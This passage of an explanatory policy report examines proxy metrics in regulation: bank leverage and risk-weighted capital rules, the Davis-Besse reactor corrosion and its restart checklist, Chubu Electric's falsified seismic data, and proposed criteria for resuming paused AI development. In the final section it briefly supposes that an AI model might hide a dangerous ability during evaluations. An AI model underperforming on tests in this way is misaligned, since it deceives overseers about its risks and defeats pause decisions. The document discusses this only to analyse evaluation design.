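Regulators were able to repair the rules without settling this argument. Basel III, which the Basel Committee first agreed in 2010, kept the risk-weighted ratio and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent. As Yang explains, the new ratio counts derivatives and off-balance-sheet commitments as well as ordinary assets. The older US leverage rule left out these commitments, so it would have missed much of the risk in banks' guarantees to conduits.

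The leverage ratio and the risk-weighted requirement constrain different banks. In the previous section's example, one bank held 100 of mortgages and another held 250 of top-rated mortgage securities, each with 4 of capital. A 3 per cent leverage ratio requires 3 from the mortgage bank, less than the 4 it must already hold under the risk-weighted requirement. The same ratio requires 7.5 from the bank with the securities, almost twice the capital it has.

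In 2017 the Basel Committee added an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the model's figure and 72.5% of the standard figure.

If a model gives 40 where the standard rules give 80, the bank must use 58. At 8 per cent, its required capital rises from 3.2 to 4.64. The bank can still benefit from a better model, but its required capital can't fall below 4.64. Simulations by Aikman and colleagues support this kind of limit. When they stopped each estimated default rate from falling below half its historical average, the model still set too little capital for the riskiest loans, but no longer did so for the others.

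There is also some evidence for using several ratios together. Buckmann and colleagues looked for thresholds that would have caught 85 per cent of the bank failures in their sample. Used alone, the leverage ratio required a threshold of 5 per cent and the risk-weighted ratio one of 9.04 per cent. When the two ratios were combined with a measure of stable funding, thresholds of 4.15 and 5.52 per cent were enough, and there were fewer false alarms. When the target was less than 80 per cent of failures, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three measures together.

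The minimum that regulators set matters too. A 3 per cent minimum lets a bank hold assets worth 33 times its capital. Haldane and Madouros estimated that a minimum of around 4 per cent best balanced missed failures against false alarms, and that it would have taken one above 7 per cent to protect the largest banks in the crisis.

### Does a leverage ratio reward risky assets?

A bank at the limit of a leverage ratio can earn more without raising capital by selling government bonds and making risky loans. This is the oldest objection to such a ratio, and it helped persuade the Basel Committee to adopt risk weights in 1988. Haldane and Madouros themselves call the problem "a classic Goodhart's Law".

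Evidence from Basel III suggests that a leverage ratio can push banks towards riskier assets. According to Marodin, many US institutions reported in 2014 that the new leverage ratio had become their tightest capital constraint. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, found that the large banks subject to the ratio then moved towards riskier, higher-yielding assets compared with other banks.

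A bank with riskier assets is not necessarily more likely to fail, because a leverage requirement also forces it to hold more capital. Grill, Lang and Smith modelled this trade-off and tested it on a large sample of EU banks. They found that a leverage requirement encouraged slightly more risk-taking, but the extra capital more than made up for it, and highly leveraged banks became significantly less likely to fail. The objection is therefore a reason to keep risk weights alongside the leverage ratio rather than to abandon the ratio.

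### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since decided that the leverage ratio binds too often. Basel III set a minimum of 3 per cent, but the largest American banks had to meet 5 per cent at the parent company and 6 per cent at its insured banking subsidiaries. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced these fixed additions with smaller ones linked to each bank's importance to the financial system, effective April 2026. They capped the addition for subsidiaries at 1 percentage point, which lowered the requirement to at most 4 per cent. The agencies wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop again, and argued that a tight limit discouraged banks from holding and trading US government debt, which carries little credit risk.

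This policy is based on the objection about risky assets, which has some merit, since a bank that avoids Treasury bonds to save capital does not become safer. But the cut applies to all of a bank's assets. Exempting only Treasuries would have dealt with the stated problem and left the limit unchanged for assets whose risk weights might be wrong.

Britain made a smaller change to its leverage rule. From January 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority raised the rule's threshold from £50 billion to £70 billion of retail deposits, mainly to reflect economic growth since it set the original figure. It also postponed the Basel III package, which contains the output floor, until January 2027 to see what the United States would do.

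The EU kept its 3 per cent leverage minimum and in January 2025 began to apply the output floor, which limits how far banks' own models can reduce their capital requirements and is meant to make their ratios easier to compare. The EU set the floor at 50 per cent for 2025 and 55 per cent for 2026, rising to the full 72.5 per cent in 2030. Until then, European banks can use their models to reduce their requirements by more than the Basel Committee intended.

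## How did a badly corroded reactor keep a clean safety rating?

Researchers could test capital ratios against dozens of bank failures. Serious reactor accidents are much rarer, so nuclear regulators have few outcomes to compare with their measures. They may not learn that a measure is misleading until something goes badly wrong.

The US industry had such a lesson in 1979, with the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant's owner had trained its control room operators to the standard set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to Time's *Energy*, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, found this standard "shallow" and inadequate for dealing with it. Devanney's *TMI Lessons* quotes the commission's view that the sheer volume of regulation "tends to focus industry attention on the meeting of regulations" and away from safety.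 In the recommendations of its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the commission warned that a company can meet every requirement without being safe. The commission had studied a single accident, and it applied this criticism to the whole industry only as far as the organisations it had examined were typical.

### From inspections to colours

By the late 1990s, the NRC's system for assessing plants had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the agency's executive director. In April 2000 the NRC replaced that system with the Reactor Oversight Process, which divides safety into seven areas, including preventing events that could start an accident, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact and protecting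 the site from sabotage.

The NRC relies on two kinds of evidence. Companies report indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, how often important equipment is out of service and how much reactor coolant leaks. NRC inspectors, some of whom work permanently at the plant, look for failures by the company. If they judge a failure to be minor, the company must still correct it, but they leave it out of their report. The NRC gives each more serious failure a colour based on its estimate of how much the failure reduced the plant's margin of safety.

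Green means very low risk, and white, yellow and red mean progressively higher risk. The reported indicators use the same colour scale. A plant with only green ratings gets the baseline inspection programme, which took about 2,165 hours a year at each site when the process began, while a plant with worse colours gets extra inspections.

None of the colours directly measures safety culture, the attitudes and habits that determine whether an organisation gives safety problems the attention they need. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners decided to infer the quality of a company's management from the plant's performance instead of assessing it separately. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, points out that a decline in management may therefore not be visible until it has produced a clear violation.

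### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. As they withdrew their machine, the nozzle tipped to one side because acid had eaten away the steel around it. The hole was the size of a pineapple and went through more than six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining, which wasn't designed to hold the reactor's pressure, had bulged slightly and begun to crack.

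If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the burst, though it was very unsure how fast the steel was corroding. GAO called the damage the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. Yet Davis-Besse had received only green ratings since the new process began.

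The acid came from the reactor's own cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through cracks in the nozzle and corroded the vessel head for at least four years. During that time the plant showed several signs of a leak:

| Sign | Usual level | 1998 to early 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified leakage (gallons a minute) | 0.06 or less | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 |
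| Cleaning of air coolers | Seldom needed | 28 times by May 2001 |
| Filters on radiation monitors | Replaced monthly | Clogged hundreds of times |

Unidentified leakage is lost coolant that a plant cannot trace to a known source. The jump to 0.8 came mainly from a faulty relief valve, which hid the smaller leak on the vessel head. The owner, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve in mid-1999, and the NRC's inspectors concluded that the repair had worked, but leakage settled at two and a half to four times its old level. The valve also explains some of the air cooler cleanings. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, 17 of the 28 cleanings came before the repair. FirstEnergy had less reason to attribute the other 11 to the valve.

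From May 1999 the filters also collected fine reddish-brown particles. A laboratory identified them as iron oxide, or rust, and thought they had probably come from a very small steam leak. At the refuelling shutdown in April 2000, FirstEnergy found and photographed red-brown boric acid on the vessel head. A company official said he had shown the pictures to one of the resident inspectors. The inspector did not remember them but told GAO he would not have thought them important at the time.

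### Why the signs led nowhere

The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of unidentified leakage, a limit it set in 1973 based on what the best available equipment could measure. A separate rule prohibited any leak through the reactor vessel or its nozzles and required the plant to shut down within 36 hours of finding one. That rule addressed the danger much more directly, but nobody could inspect the nozzles while the reactor was running. Total leakage was the figure available every day, and staff at the NRC's regional office later said that one reason they hadn't treated the signs as a serious safety issue was that leakage was under the limit.

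After the discovery, FirstEnergy estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute. Forty such leaks would have been needed to reach the limit. The nozzle could also account for at most 28 per cent of the rise in leakage that remained after the valve repair:

0.025 ÷ (0.15 − 0.06) ≈ 0.28.

A tighter limit might therefore have sent people to look for leaks, but most of the water was escaping somewhere other than the vessel head. It might also have raised many false alarms, because the calculated leakage could swing from negative to positive from one day to the next. The task force concluded that acid could destroy steel at leak rates too small for the existing systems to measure directly. The limit was a poor proxy for the condition of the vessel head, even if everyone took it seriously.

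Davis-Besse's good reputation made a closer look less likely. The regional office had limited staff and reasonably sent them to its several troubled plants. It left the post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse vacant for most of the year beginning in June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000, which included the refuelling shutdown. Regional managers also spent much less time in their assessment meetings on plants that performed well. Regulators therefore gathered less of the evidence that could have changed a good rating. But GAO was not sure that filling the vacant posts would have led anyone to pursue the leak. Nuclear plants are so large that inspectors can miss important problems, and inspectors have limited time to follow up the several hundred problem reports that a plant's owner typically writes each month.

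In 1999, five consecutive inspection reports discussed the leakage or its effects. The new process then barred inspectors from reporting minor problems, including leakage below the limit, so no NRC assessment of the plant mentioned leakage or corrosion from April 2000 until the discovery. The reporting rule probably mattered less than the limit, since the earlier reports had not led to action either. But each sign meant little alone, and the rule made it harder for a specialist elsewhere in the agency to put them together.

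### What inspectors did not know

Better indicators would have helped only if the people reading them had understood them. The NRC and the industry expected leaking coolant to flash into steam on the hot vessel head and leave dry boric acid crystals, which do little harm. If the acid stays liquid, it can eat through as much as four inches of steel a year. Some people at the NRC knew of tests that had shown this, but most did not. The regional inspector who oversaw the work on the vessel head in 2000 had not heard of the agency's bulletins on boric acid.

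The surprise was partly understandable. Only two earlier cases of such damage to a vessel head were known, both from 1987, and neither involved the kind of nozzle used at Davis-Besse, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary for the US Department of Energy. In 1993 the industry had concluded that plant staff would notice a leaking nozzle before it caused severe corrosion. The NRC agreed without checking some of the main assumptions. Other countries were more cautious. France required plants to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling, and Japan replaced the vessel heads it considered most likely to crack, even though it had not yet found any cracks in them.

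FirstEnergy had less excuse, because boric acid had already badly corroded the nuts on one of Davis-Besse's valves in 1998, dissolving one completely. The company then trained staff to recognise red-brown deposits as a sign of corroding steel and tested them on it. In May 2001 one of its engineers presented the lessons at an industry workshop, ending with a slide that read "May your boric acid always be white!", although red-brown acid had by then been on the plant's vessel head for at least a year.

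By then the company was treating the leak mainly as a cleaning problem. Clogged filters and coolers could interfere with running the plant, so managers gave them a lot of attention, but they made less effort to find the source of the leak during shutdowns, when workers could have reached it. In April 2000 a crew began to wash the vessel head, but the company removed the equipment after one day to keep to its schedule. Some managers knew that acid remained, yet work orders recorded the cleaning as complete. The company's quality auditors praised the engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head thoroughly. The auditors had read the paperwork but had not looked at the reactor or the video of it.

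### How much of this was metric displacement?

Metric displacement explains a good deal of what went wrong at FirstEnergy. The company treated a completed work order as if it meant the vessel head was clean, and put its effort into dealing with symptoms that could stop production. Cost pressure also mattered. The engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent in real terms between 1991 and 2001, and the company delayed for about ten years a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect. These findings come mainly from the NRC's task force, which had some reason to emphasise the owner's failings over the agency's own. GAO did not evaluate FirstEnergy's role because of the investigations then under way.

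For the NRC, ignorance seems to have been the larger cause. An inspector who understood what rust-coloured acid meant could have relied on the ban on nozzle leaks, however low the total leakage was. Abolishing the 1-gallon limit would not have taught inspectors what the acid meant. The colour ratings cannot have caused the original mistake, because the NRC already considered Davis-Besse a good performer under the older, more subjective system. The limit did harm by giving people who could not explain the leak a reason to stop asking about it. There is no good evidence that anyone manipulated the leakage figures, so the case is closer to that of Merton's officials, who follow a rule and lose sight of its purpose, than to that of banks that choose a favourable model.

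Senior NRC managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. From February 2003 the agency required much more thorough examinations of vessel heads. GAO thought these changes made another case of severe head corrosion unlikely any time soon, but it was less confident about problems not yet recognised. GAO asked the NRC to develop a way to detect early signs of declining safety at a plant. The NRC refused, saying this would draw it into managing the plants.

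### Formal compliance before Fukushima

Research on how Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima accident describes a more deliberate failure. Juraku and Sugawara, cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), found that the system encouraged "automated decision making" and "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Companies and officials could follow the formal procedures while serious safety issues went unresolved.

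If this is right, more training would have helped less in Japan than at Davis-Besse. The NRC's inspectors did not realise what the deposits meant, whereas strategic overlooking requires at least some people to know enough to look away. Kierans and colleagues say this superficial approach contributed directly to the disaster. That is a plausible interpretation of how institutions behaved, but it does not establish how much damage a less formal system would have prevented when the tsunami struck.

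### Have American plants become safer?

The longer American record is much better than Davis-Besse alone would suggest. If GAO was right that the corrosion was the most serious issue since 1979, the industry had gone through the whole of the 1980s and 1990s without anything worse. King's figures cover the years since then:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Accident precursors a year | Down about 60% between 2000 and 2024 |
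| Unplanned shutdowns a year | About half as many since 2020 as in 2000–2004 |
| Inspection findings worse than green | About 70% fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014 |
| Indicators worse than green | 86% fewer a year in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 |

The precursor figures are the best evidence. A precursor is an event or equipment failure that brings a plant measurably closer to core damage, and the NRC's criteria for counting one have changed little. Thirteen reactors closed over the period and four started or restarted, but King found essentially the same trends in the figures per reactor. Inspection findings are less reliable, because they also depend on how inspectors apply the rules. The number of green findings fell sharply after 2015, partly because the NRC had trained inspectors to apply the "more than minor" test more consistently.

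So US plants seem to have become safer while the NRC was judging them by indicators and colours. This counts against the view that such measures inevitably stop a regulator from noticing problems. It does not show that the measures caused the improvement, which King attributes largely to better equipment and maintenance. A national average also cannot reveal a single bad plant, and now that almost all indicators are green, they do little to help the NRC decide which plant to worry about.

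### Fewer inspections from 2026

The NRC has used this record to justify the largest change to the process since it began. Congress asked for more efficient oversight in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor owners. That July, the NRC told inspectors to check the minimum number of items in each area instead of the usual average. King's February 2026 paper proposed much larger cuts. Together, the changes would reduce inspections at a typical site by 38 per cent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year.

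The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March with amendments (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The staff had wanted to abolish a team inspection of how companies find and correct their own problems. The commissioners kept it but reduced it to once every three years. They also set the main engineering inspection at once every three years, although the staff had proposed once a year. Two resident inspectors will remain at each plant.

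The plan also raises the threshold for reporting a problem. A problem now counts as more than minor only if it has had some actual impact, such as disrupting the plant or disabling safety equipment. A smaller safety margin is minor as long as the equipment can still do its job. Leakage at a quarter of the permitted rate would presumably still go unreported. The plan cuts the time inspectors spend on boric acid corrosion, based on survey data and the industry's performance. The official who signed for Region III, the office that had overseen Davis-Besse, did not concur with King's paper.

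*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* supported the new threshold but warned that an unknown share of problems would now appear only in companies' own records. At Davis-Besse, the company's records described the vessel head as clean. Crowell also objected to King's claim that inspection time had hardly changed since 2000. Inspection time had risen to nearly 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012, so some of the safety improvement coincided with more inspection.

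The NRC is now giving the whole industry the benefit it once gave Davis-Besse, fewer inspections in return for a good record. There is a reasonable case for this if modifications have made equipment failures less dangerous, but King admits that it could delay the discovery of early signs of trouble. The agency plans to finish reviewing the changes in December 2028. Fewer findings will be poor evidence that the changes worked, because the higher threshold would reduce the number even if the plants were no safer. Crowell proposed a better test, in which inspectors would review the companies' records and check the problems that no longer appear in NRC reports.

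## What did nuclear regulators require before a stopped reactor could run again?

After the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC wrote down what FirstEnergy had to do before restarting the reactor. This makes the case the closest precedent for criteria to resume paused AI development. A few months earlier, the NRC had struggled to decide whether to stop the reactor.

### The decision to let Davis-Besse run on

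In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting. A thorough inspection required shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002.

The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak at Davis-Besse. According to GAO, all six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. FirstEnergy had not recently inspected all of Davis-Besse's nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. Any leak would have broken the plant's licence conditions, which gave the NRC grounds to order a shutdown. But NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak at Davis-Besse itself, which they could get only by stopping the reactor to look. GAO called this a "Catch-22". The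 Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit group, objected that an agency with this standard of proof would probably never order a shutdown.

The NRC also had no guidance on when to stop a plant that might be dangerous, so its staff used the guidance for licence changes, which contains five safety principles. They asked whether Davis-Besse would continue to meet the inspection requirements, keep several layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and monitor the vessel head and nozzles. In mid-September they judged that the plant met only the first, and they later doubted even that. The guidance did not tell them what to do about a plant that failed any of the principles.

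By late November the staff had sent a draft shutdown order to the commissioners. The NRC then asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February, about six weeks earlier than planned. It would also run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials considered the measures "window dressing", because a slightly lower temperature for seven weeks would hardly slow the growth of a crack. The staff gave more weight to the operator, but after approving the delay they learned that FirstEnergy meant to give the job to someone with other duties.

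The NRC also relied on a risk estimate. It put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of coolant at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that this would damage the core at 1 in 370:

1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 a year.

The NRC estimated that running the reactor for seven more weeks added a risk of about 1 in 200,000, although a simple proportional calculation gives closer to 1 in 140,000. GAO's consultants found more serious faults. The NRC's calculation ignored corrosion, which was the actual danger, and the agency had not worked out how uncertain the result was. Even this low estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted.

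The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, but had documented its deliberations so poorly that GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute either account. The agency did not send FirstEnergy its reasons until a year after the decision.

The reactor ran without incident until February, and GAO did not say that the decision was wrong. But the NRC later estimated that the lining might have burst after as little as two more months of running. FirstEnergy had first wanted to run the reactor until the end of March, which would have used up six weeks of that time. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC disagreed.

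### A checklist of 31 items

Once the reactor was off and the hole had come to light, FirstEnergy had to show that it was fit to restart. On 13 March 2002 the NRC confirmed in a letter that the company needed its approval, and listed six commitments, which included preserving the damaged metal and finding the cause. At the end of April it set up an oversight panel under Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for plants that are shut down with serious problems. The panel issued a restart checklist in August and revised it three times. The final version, in the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), has seven categories:

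| Category | Items | Example of what the NRC examined |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of the damage | 2 | The company's account of its own management failures |
| Equipment | 6 | A leak test of the new vessel head at normal operating pressure |
| Programmes | 9 | The accuracy of the company's records and its reports to the NRC |
| Organisation and staff | 2 | Whether changes in management and safety culture had worked |
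| Readiness for restart | 4 | How operators ran the plant, which inspectors watched round the clock |
| Licensing | 7 | Missing X-rays of a weld on the new vessel head |
| Earlier commitments | 1 | Completion of the six commitments from March 2002 |

Inspectors could settle most of the equipment items through direct checks. FirstEnergy had bought an unused vessel head from a cancelled plant in Michigan, and inspectors checked its manufacturing records, reviewed the leak tests and watched a test of the control rods. Other items required more judgement. The NRC accepted the company's explanation of the corrosion as "a plausible scenario" because there was no direct physical evidence to settle the details. It closed the item on how the company finds and corrects its own problems even though inspectors had found remaining deficiencies, and it accepted promises of further improvement after the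 restart. The NRC could therefore close an item when it considered the remaining problem tolerable, so a count of closed items would not show whether every problem had been fixed.

On 23 November 2003 FirstEnergy declared that the plant and its staff were ready, apart from a few well-defined jobs, and asked for approval. The NRC scheduled a meeting for 18 December but postponed it because equipment failed, operators ran into difficulties and its own inspectors found more problems. The NRC saw the premature declaration as further evidence that the company was bad at assessing itself. Inspectors later returned, found that FirstEnergy had dealt with the problems and saw no significant new ones. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, just over two years after the shutdown and three and a half months after the company had said it was ready.

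The current version of the manual chapter, the NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), explains how a panel should choose items for its list. The panel must include any problem rated white or worse, even if it had nothing to do with the shutdown, and any condition that leaves the NRC without assurance that the company "can or will" operate without undue risk. The colour threshold is easy to audit, while the assurance test lets the panel act on a broader concern if it justifies the item in a separate document. The chapter also instructs inspectors at the owner's other plants to watch for neglected equipment, in case the company diverts money to the stopped reactor.

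### How inspectors judged safety culture

Under item 4.b of the checklist, the NRC had to judge whether FirstEnergy's changes to its management and safety culture had worked. It had very few guidelines of its own for this, so its inspectors used guidance from international nuclear agencies. The NRC's inspection report, *Management and Human Performance Corrective Action Effectiveness* (2004), explains that they examined the methods FirstEnergy and an outside consultant had used to measure the culture, rather than measuring it themselves. They then checked the findings by interviewing 39 randomly chosen workers and 20 supervisors and managers.

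FirstEnergy's managers rated many attributes red, yellow, white or green, and combined them into overall ratings for policy, plant management and individuals. When the inspectors asked how they combined the ratings, the company came up with a simple average. The inspectors objected that this could hide a serious problem among minor ones and lead to an unjustified recommendation to restart. For example, if green scores 3 and red scores 0, nine greens and one red average 2.7, which rounds to green, even if the red means that operators are afraid to report faults. FirstEnergy replaced the average with a discussion of each rating. It treated yellow as good enough for a restart, and rewrote many of its definitions of yellow after the inspectors questioned them.

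The consultant's assessment was stronger. It combined five methods, including 88 interviews, observation of more than 50 activities, and a survey completed by 661 people, about 80 per cent of those at the plant. The methods gave consistent results, and the inspectors' own interviews broadly agreed with them. The assessment's main weakness was that FirstEnergy chose the people the consultant interviewed.

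In November 2003 FirstEnergy repeated a March survey that asked staff about raising safety concerns. Several key departments answered some of the questions more negatively than before. The inspectors thought the culture had improved overall, but they would not recommend closing item 4.b until they understood why the answers had worsened. This was a sensible use of the survey, because more negative answers could mean that the culture was deteriorating or that staff now felt freer to criticise, and a pass mark could not have shown which. FirstEnergy entered the results in its own system for correcting problems only after the inspectors raised the matter.

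The item was still open in the NRC's letter of 27 February 2004, and the agency had closed it by 8 March. The decision was less hurried than it looks, because the inspection had ended in December and a follow-up inspection came after it. In its approval letter, the NRC concluded that the company's changes were effective enough to give reasonable assurance against a recurrence. But the letter did not mention the survey, and the NRC had not yet published its report on the follow-up, so an outsider could not tell what had changed the inspectors' minds.

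### Conditions after the restart

The NRC required more than a completed checklist, mainly because FirstEnergy had so often failed to find its own problems. It changed the plant's licence by order, requiring the company to hire outside organisations every year for five years to assess its operations, engineering, handling of problems and safety culture. The company had to name the assessors to the NRC 90 days in advance and send in the results within 45 days of completion. It also had to inspect the bare metal at the top and bottom of the reactor vessel during a shutdown midway through the next fuel cycle. The oversight panel stayed in charge, with an extra resident inspector at the plant.

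Like the FDA's confirmatory trials, these conditions let the regulator collect more evidence while the activity continues. The NRC seems to have received the assessments it required at Davis-Besse. Its *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* (2024) reports that the agency reviewed 20 of them, which matches one a year on each of four subjects for five years. The agency also continued its extra inspections through 2009 and, according to the *Backgrounder*, was then satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with the organisational problems behind the corrosion.

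The backgrounder doesn't detail what the assessors found. It is good evidence that the NRC kept checking for five years, but weak evidence of how much the culture changed, because the agency was in effect judging its own decision. FirstEnergy also paid more than $5 million in NRC fines, the largest in the agency's history, and $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice.

### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquakes

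Chubu Electric, a Japanese company that wanted to restart its reactors, manipulated the evidence for a central safety requirement. Its Hamaoka plant stands on the coast southwest of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company shut the plant's reactors down in 2011 at the government's request, after the Fukushima disaster. It applied to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) for a review of reactor 4 in 2014 and reactor 3 in 2015, against new, stricter safety rules.

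Chubu had to establish, among other things, the strongest shaking that the plant might experience. It told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average as representative. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), Chubu employees had first picked the set they wanted, then selected the other 19 to make it look average.

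A made-up example shows why this is hard to spot. Suppose unselected simulations give peak shaking from 600 to 1,400 units, with an average of 1,000. An engineer who wants a lower figure chooses a wave that peaks at 800, runs many more simulations, and submits it with 19 others that also average 800. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find that the chosen wave is the closest of the 20 to their average. But the estimate is a fifth too low, and the reviewer could discover this only by seeing the discarded runs.

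A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208. The other 17 had too few documents to judge, according to 张 (2026), in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report. The committee concluded that the falsification had begun by 2012. An anonymous source in a Kyodo report, which nuclear-news republished as *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026), suggested that it may have begun earlier, as part of the effort to restart reactor 5 after a 2009 earthquake shook it beyond some of its design limits.

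Senior managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the application because the review was taking so long, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Senior management dismissed concerns that employees raised about the data in 2019 and 2021, World Nuclear News reported in *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

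In February 2025 a whistleblower went to the NRA instead. The regulator investigated and confirmed the falsification, and it suspended its review in December, after Chubu had admitted the falsification. In January 2026 it announced that it was scrapping the review. Its chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the fabrication "outrageous" and said that any new review would have to start from the beginning, including the data that the NRA had already approved, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

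Chubu withdrew both applications in September, and its president and chairman resigned, although the committee had not directly linked either of them to the manipulation. The company still intends to reapply after reorganising. On 26 November it submitted an improvement plan to the government and disciplined seven former executives (Jiji Press, 2026, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*). It asked Satoru Katsuno, president at the time of the misconduct, to return the equivalent of three months' pay, while the former head of its nuclear civil engineering department must return a year's pay. On 1 December Japanese media reported that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories. The authorities are likely to penalise the company by the end of the year.

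### Watching a test or trusting a calculation

The NRC found the remaining problems at Davis-Besse before the restart, while the NRA missed the manipulation at Hamaoka for a decade. Both companies had to satisfy written requirements, so having criteria cannot explain the difference. The kind of evidence each regulator could get explains it better. NRC inspectors could watch a control rod test and interview workers whom the company had not chosen. The NRA had to rely on the company's calculation because nobody can observe the largest earthquake that Hamaoka might face, much as bank supervisors relied on banks' internal models.

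A regulator in this position can repeat the calculation with its own simulations, and would probably have noticed if the company's estimates were consistently lower. In November 2026 the Communist politician Kotaro Tatsumi asked the NRA in parliament to start doing this. It declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026), a report in the party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗. The work would take time and scarce expertise, but without it the NRA will have trouble detecting another company that discards its unfavourable results.

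The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NRA. The NRC had overlooked the corrosion at Davis-Besse for years, and it examined the plant this closely only after an obvious failure, when it already distrusted the owner. The NRA had no comparable warning until the tip in 2025. Both cases show how much a regulator depends on employees who are willing to speak up. The NRC's inspectors checked whether staff at Davis-Besse could raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and found that some managers still did not fully understand or accept the idea. At Hamaoka, where managers had ignored two internal warnings, the tip succeeded because it went directly to the regulator.

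A stopped reactor is expensive, so its owner wants to restart it as soon as possible. This pressure affected the engineers who prepared the data at Hamaoka, and it may have affected the NRC itself at Davis-Besse in 2001. Two years later, when FirstEnergy asked to restart before it was ready, the NRC was in a much stronger position because the reactor was already off. The agency could postpone the meeting without having to prove that the plant was dangerous.

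## What criteria for resuming AI development have been proposed or used?

When OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in 2026, it set its own conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them, whereas FirstEnergy needed the NRC's approval to restart the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Outside researchers have proposed stricter arrangements, but most proposals are much more specific about what should stop development than about what should let it continue.

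### A higher bar for resuming than for stopping

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to create biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers pause work on similar models. The developer then investigates the failure and adds protections. Work resumes once the model reaches a "safety threshold".

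Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the threshold for resuming higher than the one that triggers the pause, so that a model may have to pass "a more demanding and more diverse set of evaluations". Requiring more tests makes a dangerous model less likely to pass by luck after repeated attempts. Suppose such a model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. Over five attempts, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). If it must pass three independent tests in the same attempt, that chance falls to about 4 per cent. Real tests would give less protection, because a model that hides an ability in one test may well hide it in the others.

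Alaga and Schuett give no value for either threshold, and expect whoever makes the decision to need discretion. They consider four options for who would decide: each developer, the developers together, an auditor they share, or a regulator advised by an auditor. They find the shared auditor especially promising, because it would apply the same tests to every company and be less biased than the companies. But Alaga and Schuett doubt developers would readily trust one auditor with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars.

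### What companies promised in their own frameworks

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy for handling severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the early frameworks set conditions for halting development if a company's protections were inadequate. By implication, the company may resume once its protections are adequate.

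The frameworks are most detailed about thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, compares the main types. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but a limit based on it can miss small, dangerous models. A limit on the risk itself would be more direct, but there is too little history of failures to estimate that risk reliably. Most companies have therefore chosen capability thresholds, which the Forum accepts are an indirect proxy for risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, has worked on making thresholds consistent in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Even with common thresholds, companies would mainly know when they need more protection, but not how much is enough.

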